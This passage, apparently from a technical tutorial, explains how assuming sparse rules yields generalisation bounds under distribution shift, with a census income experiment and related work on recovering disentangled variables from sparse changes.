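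Sparsity does not help when a spurious feature can replace the right one. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and that shape and background each count as one feature. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background then fit the training data perfectly and are equally sparse. In a test environment where half of each species stands on grass and half on sand, the background rule is wrong half the time. If cows and camels are equally common in both environments, the distribution of each feature stays the same but their joint distribution changes, so the theorem does not cover the background rule. It still covers the shape rule, but the learner cannot tell from the training data which rule to use.

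### A bound for 1,000 features

The learner does not know in advance which features matter, so it has to search through all sets of k features. There are at most nᵏ of them. Aaronson and colleagues show that the VC dimension of all the sparse rules together is at most

4d + 10k ln n.

The proof works by counting labellings. If the combined class can label D inputs in all 2ᴰ ways, at least one set of features must produce at least 2ᴰ/nᵏ of those labellings. Rules that use only one set can produce a limited number of labellings, so D cannot be large.

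For example, suppose that three of 1,000 features are relevant and that the rules are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Linear rules on three features have a VC dimension of 4, so the bound is 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 × ln 1,000 ≈ 16 + 207 = 223. Linear rules that can use all 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001.

The advantage of assuming sparsity grows with the number of irrelevant features. With a million features, three of them relevant, the bound is only about 430. But the advantage disappears if too many features are relevant. With 14 relevant features out of 1,000, the formula gives 1,027, more than the 1,001 for unrestricted linear rules.

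The larger benefit is that the environments need to agree on far fewer features. The theorem could require the joint distribution of all 1,000 features to stay the same if rules may use all of them, but that distribution involves at most six features if each rule uses three. By contrast, the distance in the domain-adaptation bound can reach its maximum when a single irrelevant pixel changes colour.

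Even on those six features, the training and test distributions need not match exactly. The guarantee still holds if any event involving them with a test probability of at least ε is at least r times as likely in training as in testing. The number of examples needed then rises roughly in proportion to 1/r.

### Directions instead of features

A rule can be simple without being sparse. If a label depends on whether the average reading of 1,000 thermometers is above 20 degrees, it depends on every feature but on only one combination of them. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to such rules, which they call subspace juntas and which apply some function to k weighted sums of the features. The guarantee has the same form, except that the training and test environments must agree on the weighted sums that f and h use.

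The number of examples needed grows because there are infinitely many possible weighted sums to search. Linear rules based on any three weighted sums of 1,000 features are the same as the linear rules on all 1,000 features, so their VC dimension is again 1,001. For a broad family that includes many neural networks, the VC dimension grows in proportion to n when the other quantities are fixed. Without restrictions on the function applied to the sums, the VC dimension can be infinite, even if that function is fixed in advance.

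### Labels that no sparse rule fits

The theorem so far assumes that f labels every input correctly in both environments. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for noisy or changing labels, where the learner picks the sparse rule with the fewest training errors. With enough examples,

test risk of h ≤ (lowest training risk + λ)/r + ε.

As in domain adaptation, λ is the best joint error. The set A now contains the features that h or the best joint rule uses. The number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

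The example of the countries with low and high towns shows how much the bound depends on λ. When the learner can choose only between "always low" and the frost rule, the lowest training risk is 10% and λ is 38%. Frost is 0.43 times as common in the first country as in the one with more high towns, so r is 0.43 and the bound is (10% + 38%)/0.43, or about 112%. A bound above 100% guarantees nothing, even though the rules use at most one feature. Ignoring irrelevant features does not help when the relevant feature's relation to the label changes.

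### Incomes in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps in practice, using US census data from 2024. They trained linear models to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000, then tested the models on Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task. They penalised the size of the weights, which set many of them to zero, and tried 17 penalty strengths. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for people earning above and below $50,000.

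| Columns with non-zero weights | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 columns. With more than that, the models began to use columns whose frequencies differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association, not a test of their theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses.

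The effect is also small over most of the range. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on other Californians would have kept about 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points in Texas. Accuracy in Texas fell steeply when the penalty almost disappeared, from 82.9% with 672 columns to 77.3% with 702. Because the number of columns hardly changed, larger weights probably explain more of this drop than the extra columns do. The experiment therefore does not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's finding that well-tuned models with all the features did best in new environments.

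### The choice of variables

Both kinds of sparsity depend on the variables chosen to describe the data. If "cat XOR pixel colour" were a basic feature in place of "cat", the unwanted rule would be the sparser one. Subspace juntas do not remove this problem, because XOR is not a weighted sum. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner observes the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. This assumption is reasonable for a table with one column per measurement, but less so for photographs, where no single pixel represents a cat.

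Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone do not determine the right variables. In a disentangled representation, each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. If the data come from two or more independent factors, infinitely many ways of completely mixing those factors produce exactly the same distribution of data.

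The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following the standard normal distribution. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables, and anyone who knows u and v can calculate z₁ and z₂. A program that draws images from u and v can therefore produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that uses z₁ and z₂. If the factors have other continuous distributions, one can convert each to a standard normal variable, mix them in the same way and convert back.

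Mixing the factors removes both kinds of sparsity. If a new environment raises the average of z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged, the averages of u and v both rise by 0.71. A rule that sets the label to 1 when z₁ is positive depends on only one of the original factors, but it depends on both u and v.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. Settings and random starting values affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. They also found no clear evidence that disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. However, the theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it ignores structure that real data may have, which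 could lead a method to the right factors in practice.

### Recovering variables from sparse changes

Sparsity can supply some of this structure if the learner observes more than one set of unlabelled data. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The learner sees a series of images and the actions somebody takes, but not the objects' positions. It looks for hidden variables that explain the images, with as few arrows as possible from actions and earlier positions to later positions.

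This works because an action that affects only z₁ needs one arrow in the original description but two in the one that uses the mixed variables u and v, so a learner that prefers fewer arrows chooses the original. The method can still leave some factors mixed. If actions affected only the robot, and nothing in the objects' earlier movements distinguished the tree from the ball, mixing those two positions would add no arrows. Lachapelle and colleagues describe exactly which factors can stay mixed for a given graph. They assume that the hidden variables do not affect each other within a time step, and they tested the method only on synthetic data.

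Known categories can take the place of actions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of images of sharks and turtles. Both animals live in the ocean, but only the shark is a predator and only the turtle has a shell. A learner that prefers as few links as possible between animals and concepts can separate the concepts that belong to one animal from those of the other, if the images vary enough. It can separate every concept only if the animals differ in enough ways, but the comparison of two animals is valid even if others are too similar for that.

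The link between hidden factors and measurements can also be sparse. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) assumes that some measurements, called anchor features, each depend on only one factor. Two anchor features can then reveal the factor they share if they respond to it in the same way, apart from scale.

These results assume that suitable variables exist and that their links or changes are sparse, instead of assuming that the right variables are already known. This is an improvement because nobody has to name the variables for the learner. However, the recovered variables are useful in a new environment only if changes there are sparse in the same variables, and the earlier actions, categories or measurements cannot guarantee that.

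A related approach counts changed pixels instead of changed mechanisms. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) studies shifts that affect only part of an image, such as a new background behind a cow. A learner can handle these shifts if the unchanged part still determines the label. But a small change to the top stroke of a handwritten 7 can make it look like a 1, and the rest of the image does not show which digit the writer intended.
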